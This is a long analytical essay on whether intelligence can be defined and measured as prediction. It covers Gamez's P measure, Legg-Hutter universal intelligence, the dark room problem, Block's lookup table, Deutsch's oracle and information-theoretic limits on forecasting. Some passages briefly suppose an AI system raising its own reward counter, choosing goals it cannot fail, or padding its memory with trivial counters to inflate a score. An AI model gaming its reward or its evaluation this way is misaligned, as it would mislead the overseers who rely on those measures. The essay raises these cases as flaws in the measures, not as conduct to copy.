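David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, proposes a measure in *P* (2025) that would place humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, one on which "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for weight. He had set out a five-step calculation for an earlier version in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).

1. List the agent's internal states, such as the readings of its sensors, and the probabilities it gives to their later values.
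2. Compare each forecast with the actual probabilities. The match is 1 − H, where H is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a completely wrong one scores 0.
3. Add up the matches for every internal state, at every time, in every situation that the agent can tell apart.
4. Compress the list of predictions and multiply the sum by K/L, the compressed length divided by the original length.
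5. Do the same in other environments and add the results. Then multiply by the complexity of all the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities.

Step 4 prevents an agent from earning a high score by repeatedly predicting that nothing will change, because such predictions compress to almost nothing. Step 5 prevents it from earning the same credit twice. If an agent scores 100 in each of two identical mazes, a description of both is no longer than a description of one, so the factor is 1/2 and the total is 100. If the mazes have nothing in common, the factor is close to 1 and the total is close to 200.

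Gamez compares forecasts with the agent's own later states because different creatures perceive the same surroundings differently. In his example, a person, a dog and a small robot are in the same room. The robot detects only distances, while the dog maps the room's smells in detail. It would be unfair to test the person on those smells or the dog on colours it can't see.

Gamez tested the 2021 version on a simulated agent in a maze. The agent could sense its own square and the squares in front and on either side, and it could turn or jump forward. It predicted what it would sense next from past experience, and where it had none, it gave every possibility the same probability. Gamez first switched off its learning and had it try every move in every position, which gave him the true probabilities. He then switched learning on and followed P as the agent explored. He calls P crystallised intelligence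 and its rate of change fluid intelligence. The 2025 paper reports one experiment with a maze and another with an agent that predicted time-series data (measurements taken one after another), and concludes that the measure worked in both.

These experiments show that P can be calculated for small systems, but not that it measures intelligence, which would require comparing its rankings with other evidence. Gamez could also find the true probabilities in the maze by trying everything, whereas an examiner usually sees only what happens. Suppose a sensor has an 80% chance of detecting a wall, and the examiner compares each forecast with the single reading that follows. Someone who honestly forecasts 80% will average a match of 0.59, while someone who always says 100% will average 0.80. Used this way, the Hellinger match rewards exaggeration, which the log score was designed to prevent.

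Gamez himself lists other problems. An agent could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step, then predict them perfectly in every environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world. Random guesses also earn some credit, which he would subtract. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) raises the case of an agent that deliberately predicts wrongly. It scores lower than a blind guesser on measures like P, although it might need to know the right answer to avoid it every time.

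### Scoring rewards instead

The best-known alternative is the measure that Legg and Hutter built from their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π receives observations and rewards from an environment μ and responds with actions. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

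V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest description. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but a good agent will change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

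Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is not very intelligent on this measure. It earns a high reward only at chess, which has a tiny weight because its rules are complex. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it learns something in almost every environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score. It predicts with an extension of Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI and Υ can't be computed.

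Gamez rejects reward as a measure of intelligence for several reasons. If two agents make the same plan for moving a heavy rock and only one is strong enough to carry it out, the stronger one will score as more intelligent. An AI system might choose goals that it can't fail to reach, or increase the number that records its reward. People also find beer and television highly rewarding, although enjoying them takes little intelligence.

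Most of these objections apply more to practical tests than to the formula. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the rewards, so the agent can't choose easy ones. Muscles can also count as part of the environment, so that both agents face the rock with the same strength. Gamez's objection that nobody can calculate Υ is stronger. His own measure replaces K with ordinary compression software, which makes it calculable for small systems, but the result depends on the software. An agent that predicts the digits of π would get nearly full credit for complexity if a ZIP program measured it, and almost none under the true K.

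### The choice of machine

All these measures depend on a reference machine, or on software that stands in for one. A machine could have a one-bit instruction for printing the first million digits of π, and on that machine those digits would be simpler than almost anything else.

An odd choice of machine does limited damage to pure prediction. The forecaster starts with odd expectations, but it sees what happens whether or not its forecast was right, and it corrects itself. Its additional error is at most the length of the translator, though that might still matter a great deal when data are scarce. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if every program on a machine is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m mistakes.

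For agents that act, the damage has no such limit. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI nearly certain that any departure from a given routine will bring zero reward forever, so AIXI never departs from it and never finds out that it was wrong. If the routine is to predict one digit in three correctly, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin. Judged by a normal machine, such an AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some machine gives it nearly the highest score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly shows that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment.

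Forbidding contrived machines would require a neutral way to identify them, and nobody has found one. One attempt rated machines by how easily they imitate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal would allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard. The result favours prediction over reward as a basis for measuring intelligence, at least where data are plentiful.

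### The choice of questions

Weighting by simplicity also gives too little weight to complex environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that an agent's Legg-Hutter score depends almost completely on its performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about the length of a dozen typed characters. Most things that people need intelligence for, from diagnosing an illness to running a shop, would hardly affect the score.

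Giving every possibility the same weight is worse, because a test can separate good predictors from bad ones only if it favours some possibilities over others. Two five-digit binary strings begin with 0101, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If both count equally, a forecaster who has noticed the pattern does no better than one who has not, and the same is true of longer strings. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and Hibbard (2008) proved one for a finite version of the Legg-Hutter measure in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*.

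Gamez accepts that intelligence is always relative to a set of environments, since no known creature can understand them all. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with a single scale for humans, animals and machines. P tests each agent on predictions about its own senses, so different creatures don't face the same test. It also adds up matches across all of an agent's internal states, so an agent with more sensors will usually score higher even if its algorithm is no better. An agent's P score therefore doesn't show whether it predicts well because of its inputs or its algorithm, and the claims about inputs and algorithms rely on that distinction.

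### Whether intelligence lies on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale of intelligence could be right. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goal and environment, and an agent may be excellent at some and hopeless at others. To give the agent one number, someone has to sort abilities into types and weight each type. One way of doing this might rate a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible way would give a very different figure. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman skills with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. On their view, such a mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it.

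Their definition concerns goals, but the argument applies equally to prediction. Which of two people predicts better can depend on how much each subject counts, and no fact about either person determines the right weights. Suppose Anna's forecasts of the weather average 0.1 bits above the lowest possible score and Ben's average 0.4, while for elections Anna's excess is 0.5 bits and Ben's is 0.3. If both subjects count equally, Anna is better, with an average excess of 0.30 bits to Ben's 0.35. If elections count three times as much as the weather, Ben is better, with 0.325 bits to Anna's 0.40.

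One reply is that abilities tend to be correlated. When they are, most reasonable weightings rank systems in much the same order, and a single number loses little information. The correlation of −0.956 among code models is evidence for this, but it comes from similar systems doing related work, so it is little help in comparing a code model with a crow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point depends on the correlations between abilities being weak, which they think is true between species and, to some extent, within them.

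Another reply is that useful measures often contain arbitrary choices. An inflation rate depends on which basket of goods statisticians choose, and a pensioner's inflation differs from a student's. Governments use the rate anyway because the basket is public and stays roughly the same from year to year. A measure of predictive intelligence with a published list of questions and weights could be useful in the same way, but it would describe performance only on that list.

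"Degree of intelligence" therefore has a usable meaning when the questions, inputs and score are fixed. Two predictors' average log scores then differ by a definite number of bits, which can be calculated without knowing the entropy. Saying that one has half the avoidable error of the other requires the entropy, which is usually unknown outside games and simulations. Without a fixed list of questions, one mind can still be called more intelligent than another if it predicts at least as well on every kind of question and better on some, because then no choice of weights can reverse the order. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence makes nearly this comparison, since it requires a mind to exceed humans in virtually all domains. But a graph that shows intelligence doubling every year needs a single scale, and none of these measures provides one that is independent of its designer's choices.

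## Goals, action and explanation as objections to the definition

Chen describes two people who predict rain. One takes an umbrella, and the other doesn't and gets wet. Their predictions were equally good, so under the predictive definition they are equally intelligent, although most people would say the first had more sense. Chen also describes a student who has allowed 30 minutes to walk to school and finds after 20 that she is only halfway there. She can predict that she will be late, but the prediction alone gives her no reason to run.

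### Prediction and steering

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares handle such cases by dividing intelligence into prediction and steering. A weather model only predicts. The chess program Stockfish steers, but only on a chessboard, where it brings about checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

Steering has a free parameter that prediction lacks, which is the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares say that systems converge as their predictions become more accurate, but not as they get better at steering. Two systems trained to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky will both come to expect blue, grey or black. But two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can agree on every forecast and still work towards opposite outcomes.

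Nobody can tell whether Chen's second walker was foolish without knowing what he wanted. Suppose that rain is 80% likely, and that the first walker rates the discomfort of carrying an umbrella at 1 and of getting wet at 5. Her average discomfort without the umbrella would be 4, so she should take it. If the second walker is on his way to swim in a lake and rates both at 1, his average discomfort without the umbrella would be 0.8, so he is right to leave it at home. If his ratings are the same as hers and he still leaves it, he has chosen badly.

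In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when such numbers can describe an agent's choices between gambles with known probabilities. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, must never rank gambles in a circle, and must meet two further conditions on how it treats mixtures of gambles. If it meets all four conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has a circular ranking. He would pay a penny for each swap to a drink he prefers, and after three swaps he would have his original drink and three fewer pennies.

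Yudkowsky and Soares take the theorem to show that any agent pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. But the theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utility function from an agent's choices. Both results distinguish probabilities, which can be scored against events, from utilities, which no observation can show to be wrong. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, this does not show that a mind contains two separate parts.

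They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for next to nothing and the fox refuses. Either the refusal or the jumping was a mistake, depending on whether he wanted the grapes. He has let a failure of steering (not getting the grapes) change a prediction (how they would taste).

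McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, proposes to avoid the need for an outside goal by completing the Legg-Hutter measure with a reward derived from the environment itself. But someone must still choose which resource the reward is based on, such as program length, running time or energy.

A defender of the predictive definition can reply that once the goal is fixed, choosing well depends almost entirely on prediction. A chess player who could foresee the result of every legal move would only have to pick a winning one from the few dozen available in a typical position. Weak players lose mostly because they don't foresee the results of their moves.

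There are two problems with this reply. First, an observer can measure steering without asking the player to forecast anything. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky notes that he would make the same guess about Garry Kasparov's next move as about a lesser grandmaster's. His belief that Kasparov is the better player means that he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport can't predict the turns but can predict where they will end up. Second, most situations in life don't come with a complete list of options, as chess does. Someone has to think of taking an umbrella before anyone can compare the results of taking it and leaving it.

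Good prediction in turn requires steering. Predicting how some part of the physical world behaves may require a new theory, and finding that theory may require experiments. A physicist halfway through building an apparatus may realise that she needs stronger magnets and change her plan. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even choosing what to think about, and in what order, is a kind of steering.

This helps the predictive definition somewhat, since no mind could predict well across many fields without being able to plan. But the definition fully captures the ability to plan only when predictors have to find their own evidence. A fair comparison of two algorithms gives both the same inputs, so it does not test how well either can get better ones.

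### The dark room

Predictive processing seems to make a separate faculty for choosing unnecessary. According to Andy Clark, a man's desire for a glass of water is a prediction that he is drinking one. The prediction is false, so it produces errors, and he removes them by drinking. A single process of reducing error would then explain both his beliefs and his actions.

But an agent with no other aim could reduce its errors more easily by sitting in a dark, empty room where nothing happens. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, examine several replies to this objection, including that hunger would drive the agent out. The Brains Blog's *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* defends a version of this reply. On this view, the brain minimises error on average and over the long run, and anyone who stays in the room will eventually face things they don't expect in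 the long run, such as hunger and loneliness.

Hunger, however, is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein, whom Sun and Firestone quote, imagines lying with his eyes shut and predicting perfectly that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The landlord is harder to predict, but an agent that cared only about prediction error could fit a stronger lock to keep visitors out.

Curiosity is a more promising answer. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This explains why a predictor might leave the room, but not everything people do outside it. Sun and Firestone point out that people dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, and that some seek out surprise for its own sake. Clark himself accepts that useful exploration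 does not explain all such motives.

Karl Friston replies that the dark room is surprising, because people do not expect to be in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the point formally by distinguishing the uncertainty of an agent's states in themselves from their uncertainty relative to the agent's model of the world. Evolution has given animals models in which dehydration or low blood sugar is improbable, and therefore surprising.

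Suppose a woman's inherited model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being in a dark, silent room and 1 in 50 to being in an ordinary kitchen. By the log score, her surprise is about 10 bits for each moment in the room and 5.6 bits for each moment in the kitchen, so if she minimises surprise, she will go to the kitchen.

This gets her out of the room, but it changes what "prediction" means. If someone asks her, after ten minutes in the dark, whether it will still be dark a minute later, she will say it almost certainly will. If she gives that a probability of 99% and is right, her forecast scores 0.01 bits. Her inherited figure of 0.1% would score about 10 bits for every minute she stayed. The inherited figure is a terrible forecast, and it gets her out only because she treats it as a standard the world has to meet, which people ordinarily call a desire.

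The mathematics of active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, makes this explicit. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that an agent without preferences minimizes free energy when its model fits the world. Adding "prior preferences" to the model moves the minimum to outcomes that the agent prefers. These preferences solve the dark room problem, and they vary with the animal, so a bat might be content in a dark room.

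Sun and Firestone also worry that predictions about oneself can explain any behaviour. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement shapes all behaviour, and said that people who talk to themselves in private are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so loose that it explained nothing. Likewise, if a theory says that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, no behaviour could count against it.

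Fixed predictions fail too, because if "I drink when I'm thirsty" could never change, nobody could go on hunger strike or keep a religious fast. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that goals are predictions with high precision, and that precision can change. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. No goal always comes first, so a hunger striker's cause can outweigh his appetite. This flexibility lets the theory fit the cases, but Klein answers that a theory of motivation must also describe how real brains, with limited space, speed and energy, produce behaviour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that something else in the mind must supply the goals, since otherwise it would be a miraculous coincidence that people's false predictions are mostly of pleasant and useful things.

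None of this refutes the definition of intelligence as prediction, which concerns an ability that someone can have without caring about prediction. But it does rule out rating minds by their average log score on whatever they happen to meet, because the occupant of the dark room would rank first. It also means that active inference can't defend the definition against Chen's umbrella example, because its account of action depends on predictions that would score badly under a proper scoring rule.

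### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine for typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of everything it prints, including any clever puns.

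He compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly while the grandmasters are playing each other.

Block's objection to defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies also applies to defining it as prediction. A hypothetical machine could look up its forecasts in a table that lists every possible series of past observations, each with the best available probability for the next one. No predictor that saw only those observations could have a better expected log score. Unfamiliar questions wouldn't reveal that the machine was using a table, because the table covers them too. The machine would even appear to learn, because the entries for long series already take earlier observations into account.

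No one could build the machine, because it would have to cover too many possible histories. A gardener who records only whether it rained has 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after 300 days, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block puts the number of conversations in his own example at roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because his argument is about what the word "intelligence" means.

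A definition could exclude the table by adding a condition about method. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The definition could therefore require good predictions made without such an explosion. Block answers that adding this condition concedes his point that intelligence depends on what happens inside. He also finds the condition unclear. If it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, human brains may fail, since they may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some smaller version of his machine may pass. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument is hard to extend to the table of forecasts, because its forecasts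 would exactly match those of an ideal predictor with the same observations.

Carnap's method offers a better defence. It requires a replacement for an everyday concept to fit most of the cases in which people have used the old one, and a machine too large for the universe is not one of those cases. Block anticipates this kind of defence and says it would carry some weight if anyone had given the slightest reason to think that such a definition would make theories more fruitful. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the predictive definition leads to laws, which it has not yet done for human forecasters. Accuracy over a wide range of questions is still good evidence of intelligence, because no real system could achieve it with a lookup table alone.

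### The oracle that never explains

In "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but offers no explanations. Engineers could enter the design of a spaceship and learn that it would explode on takeoff, but not why or how to prevent it. They would also have to design the ship themselves. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but not theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives the result of any experiment that someone manages to carry out.

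No mind could beat this oracle's log score on the outcome of an experiment, so the oracle would be supremely intelligent under the predictive definition, at least about experiments. Deutsch thinks it would understand no more than a laboratory does. He takes a similar view of compression. A formula for the positions of the planets is shorter than the astronomers' archives and also covers future positions, but someone who memorises it understands the planets no better than someone who memorises the archives. Einstein's general theory of relativity does provide understanding, because it explains the motions by the curvature of space and time. Explanations also help researchers choose which theories to test. Nobody tests the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, although it makes a clear prediction, because it doesn't explain how the grass would work.

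The engineers could never ask about every possible spaceship design, since there are about 10³⁰¹ designs even if each takes only 1,000 bits to describe. But they could ask what would be in the final report if fifty good engineers worked on the problem for thirty years. That is an experiment, and its outcome is a document containing a design and the reasons it works. An oracle that can predict every experiment must therefore be able to supply explanations. Similarly, on a small scale, language models can produce explanations because they learn to predict text that people have written, and people write explanations.

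Deutsch has a partial answer, because he notes that many experiments would be too complicated to describe to the oracle. The work of fifty engineers over thirty years would surely be too complicated as well. But that is a practical limit, whereas he concluded that even perfect, universal prediction is no substitute for explanation.

Deutsch allows that people might be almost satisfied with weather predictions alone if these were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so explanations help. If he hears that tomorrow will be windy, he will take more precautions if the explanation is a distant hurricane than if it is a nearby area of high pressure. But the explanation is useful here because it lets him make further predictions. Walters, in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, suggests on evolutionary grounds that understanding may be linked to prediction in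 this way. Deutsch thinks that such views confuse means with ends, like saying that the purpose of a spaceship is to burn fuel.

Even if he is right about the purpose of science, he may be wrong about intelligence. The stronger objection to the definition in his example is that somebody has to know what to ask. A log score measures answers to questions an examiner has already chosen, so it doesn't measure the ability to think of a question or a design that nobody had considered.

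### Minds that might not need to predict

Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, accepts that smarter people tend to predict better, and he had earlier proposed a definition of intelligence based on achieving predictable rewards. But he doubts that the connection holds for minds vastly beyond the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case prediction could matter less to them than concepts nobody has yet thought of. Pursuing reward might also be a habit of young minds that live with scarcity. His example of an alternative is the thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. He also quotes Matt Mahoney, who says that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney does not think that the intelligence of any of them is related to prediction.

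The objection about time is weak against prediction in the broad sense, which includes assigning probabilities to past and present events. A mind that experienced all of history at once would still be uncertain about anything it had not observed, so it would still have things to predict unless it had observed everything.

Of Mahoney's examples, humanity fits the predictive definition better than evolution does. Humanity predicts collectively, for instance through the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the market as a better forecaster of short-term share prices, across a wide range of companies, than any individual. Natural selection, however, produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything, so supporters of the definition have to say that evolution is not intelligent. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means giving up the idea that anything able to produce such designs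 must be intelligent.

Goertzel calls his thoughts speculative, and no one can currently test his remaining suggestion, that unknown concepts might suit such minds better. The suggestion is a reason to treat the definition as provisional, but not to drop it for the minds that people can study now.

### Adding benefit to prediction

Chen responds to the umbrella problem by extending the definition. Under his Extended Predictive Hypothesis, intelligence combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The benefit has to come from the prediction, so a gambler who wins by luck does not qualify.

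Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger and revises its probabilities as evidence arrives, such as when planning a route across a city. Reactive prediction is a fast response based on recognising a pattern, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging the value of the situations they would lead to. A weather model can do neither, so it no longer counts as intelligent.

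In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil for now, expecting the price to fall. The other reserves olive presses at a reasonable price and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. Their forecasts are the same, but the second person has thought of a better action. Chen would test both forecasting and the ability to think of good actions with a simulated laundry. An examiner could ask a person or a robot when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, then measure how damp the clothes were at the end.

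Someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit. If an animal licks its wound, an observer who believes that licking helps wounds heal will call this intelligent, but one who believes that it causes infection will not. Chen accepts this subjectivity because the everyday concept of intelligence has it too. He also allows agents to value things above themselves, so a parent who sacrifices for her children can count as benefiting. "Benefit" then means success by the agent's own values, which is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares call steering.

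Even someone who always chooses sensibly may not benefit more from a more accurate forecast. If she has the first walker's dislikes (1 unit for carrying an umbrella, 5 for getting wet), she should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The table shows how much worse off two mistaken forecasts would leave her.

| True chance of rain | Her forecast | Avoidable log score (bits) | Her choice | Avoidable cost (units) |
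|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.28 | Takes the umbrella | 0 |
| 25% | 15% | 0.05 | Leaves it at home | 0.25 |

The forecast with the much larger error does her no harm, while the one with the smaller error leads her to the wrong choice. It is impossible to tell this from a log score without knowing what she wants.

Chen is inconsistent about how the two abilities combine. His definition requires both, but he also writes that someone who predicts poorly and is very good at thinking of possible actions would still have high intelligence. If strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, it is unclear why an excellent weather model should not count as intelligent. Chen does not propose a rule for combining the abilities, but multiplying the two scores would exclude the weather model, since its gainability is zero, and still give the inventive but inaccurate person some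 credit.

The role of goals also affects Chen's verdict on current AI. He concludes that today's widely used commercial AI agents aren't intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. Yet an agent that plans a task, checks its work and tries another approach is generating possible actions and judging their results. It usually does this for a user's purposes, which disqualifies it only if the values have to be its own. Chen allows people to act for the benefit of others, so he would need a further reason to deny the same to machines.

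The extended definition therefore defines intelligence by both prediction and goals. It treats prediction as how an intelligent agent succeeds, unlike definitions that count success however the agent achieves it. But a limit on prediction is no longer necessarily a limit on intelligence. Even if both people in the olive example had the best possible forecast, the one who thought of renting out presses would still be more intelligent.

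## How the available inputs bound what can be predicted

A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. Then it drops, and may land on an animal whose blood it can drink. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. Poth and colleagues treat the drop as a risky prediction, because a tick that misses must spend a lot of energy climbing back up. The smell indicates a mammal reliably enough to make the risk worthwhile.

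The domain of Uexküll's tick, meaning the questions its inputs carry information about, includes little more than whether a mammal is nearby. If a deer and a dog smell the same to the tick, it can't predict which it will land on, and a larger brain wouldn't help. According to the claim about inputs, every mind is in this position on some questions.

Real ticks have a wider domain than Uexküll thought. In *Ticks home in on body heat*, Carr and Salgado (2019) released ticks in a box a metre long with one end wall warmed to imitate human skin. The ticks walked towards the warm wall, but stopped when the experimenters covered the wall with aluminium foil, which blocks radiant heat, or plugged a small pit on the ticks' front legs with wax. Carr and Salgado estimate that a female of one species could detect a person's heat from up to 4 metres away in ideal conditions. An examiner with poor equipment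 can easily underestimate a domain. Earlier researchers had concluded that ticks don't respond to radiant heat, but their heat source was faulty. When Carr and Salgado rebuilt it with water at 37 °C inside, its surface radiated as if it were at 24.6 °C.

### Measuring what the inputs tell

Suppose it rains in the gardener's village on half of all days, and her barometer is low on half of all mornings. Rain follows 80% of the low readings and 20% of the others. Without the barometer, her best forecast is 50% every day, which scores 1 bit. With it, she can forecast 80% after a low reading and 20% otherwise, which averages 0.72 bits.

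Information theorists call this 0.72 bits the conditional entropy of the rain given the barometer, and write it H(Y|X), where Y is the thing predicted and X stands for the inputs. It is the irreducible uncertainty for anyone who has only the barometer. Subtracting it from the original entropy gives the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

No procedure that uses only the needle can average less than 0.72 bits. It receives the same input on every morning with a low needle, so it must give the same forecast each time, and the best single forecast for those mornings is 80%. Varying the forecast by tossing coins only makes the average worse.

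Irreducible uncertainty also limits how often anyone can be right. Xie derives Fano's inequality in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on information theory. If there are N possible answers, the chance of naming the wrong one is at least (H(Y|X) − 1)/log₂ N. A detective with 1,024 equally likely suspects starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. If his clues carry 4 bits of information about the culprit, 6 bits remain, and he will accuse the wrong person at least half the time whatever method he uses. A tighter version for yes-or-no questions shows that someone with only the barometer will be wrong about rain at least 20% of the time.

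MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that extra inputs never reduce the mutual information, but a particular input can still leave a forecaster less certain. Suppose a lawn is wet if it rained overnight or if the sprinkler ran, and each happens independently on half of all nights. The chance that the lawn is wet is 75%, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. If a forecaster learns that the sprinkler was off, she lowers her estimate to 50%, and her uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If she learns that it ran, she is certain the lawn is wet. On average, learning whether the sprinkler ran reduces her uncertainty to 0.5 bits.

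Two inputs can also determine an outcome together even when neither helps predict it alone. A staircase light often has a switch at each end, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. An examiner therefore can't work out a mind's domain by checking its inputs one at a time.

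Domains don't have sharp boundaries. If deer pass mostly at dusk, the smell of butyric acid carries a little information about the time of day, and therefore about the position of the sun. Strictly speaking, the tick's domain includes every question the smell carries any information about, and there may be many. It makes more sense to ask how many bits the inputs carry about a question than whether the question lies inside the domain.

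### Why no algorithm can add information

The theorem behind the claim about inputs is the data processing inequality. In Xie's words, "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Let F be whatever an algorithm computes from the inputs X, such as a forecast, a summary or a long chain of reasoning. The theorem states that F can't carry more information about the target Y than X does:

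I(F;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof calculates in two ways the information that the inputs X and the algorithm's output F together carry about the target Y. One way is to start with the information in the inputs, I(X;Y), and add whatever the output provides beyond it. The output adds nothing, because it is computed only from the inputs and possibly random numbers unrelated to the target. The total is therefore I(X;Y).

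The other way is to count the output's information about Y first, then add any further information the inputs provide. This extra amount can't be negative, so the total is at least I(F;Y). Since both totals are the same, I(F;Y) can't be larger than I(X;Y).

If blur has made 3 and 8 look identical in a photograph of a number plate, a program that sharpens the photograph can still print a crisp 8, but the crispness is no evidence that the plate had an 8 on it. If the program picks the right digit more often than chance, it must have used something other than the photograph, such as a record of which numbers are common on plates.

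Processing doesn't have to lose information. Xie gives the example of a bent coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. After a thousand tosses, the total number of heads is what statisticians call a sufficient summary, because it contains all the information the tosses provide about that chance. Discarding the order of the tosses loses none of that information.

The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. If only one sensible text fits a message in an unbroken code, the message counts as carrying all the information in that text, even though a reader with limited compute might never extract it. The inequality therefore gives an upper limit on prediction, and real minds may fall well below it.

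### A hundred coins and one more

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, argues that people who treat intelligence as a general ability to solve problems overlook how much the limit on performance varies between fields. In his example, a fair coin is tossed 100 times, and the share of heads sets the probability that a second coin lands heads. If 55 of the 100 tosses land heads, that probability is 55%. A forecaster sees all 100 results and has to predict how the second coin lands.

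She can ignore the order of the tosses, because only the number of heads matters. The possible sequences therefore fall into 101 groups, one for each number of heads from 0 to 100. The entropy of these groups is the forecasting complexity, the average number of bits she must keep about her inputs to predict as well as possible. The physicist Peter Grassberger proposed the idea in 1986, and *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (2011) traces the name to a paper he wrote with Zambella in 1988. Grassberger did not explain how to find the groups. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Crutchfield and Young solved this by putting two histories in the same group whenever they lead to the same probabilities for what comes next.

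Predictive efficiency is the mutual information divided by the forecasting complexity. It can't exceed 1, because a summary can't contain more information about something else than it contains in total. Gietelink Oldenziel overstates the efficiency in his post's example.

| Quantity | His figure | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the last coin after seeing the others (bits) | 0.98 | 0.993 |
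| Mutual information (bits) | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| Forecasting complexity (bits) | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Predictive efficiency | 0.0046 | 0.0017 |

If 55 of the 100 tosses land heads, the last coin has an entropy of 0.9928 bits, which is 0.0072 less than for a fair coin. The reduction is almost proportional to the square of the distance from 50 heads. That squared distance averages 25, the same as for a count of 55, so the average reduction is also about 0.0072 bits. The correction strengthens his point, since the forecaster has to keep track of more than 4 bits to gain less than 0.01 bits.

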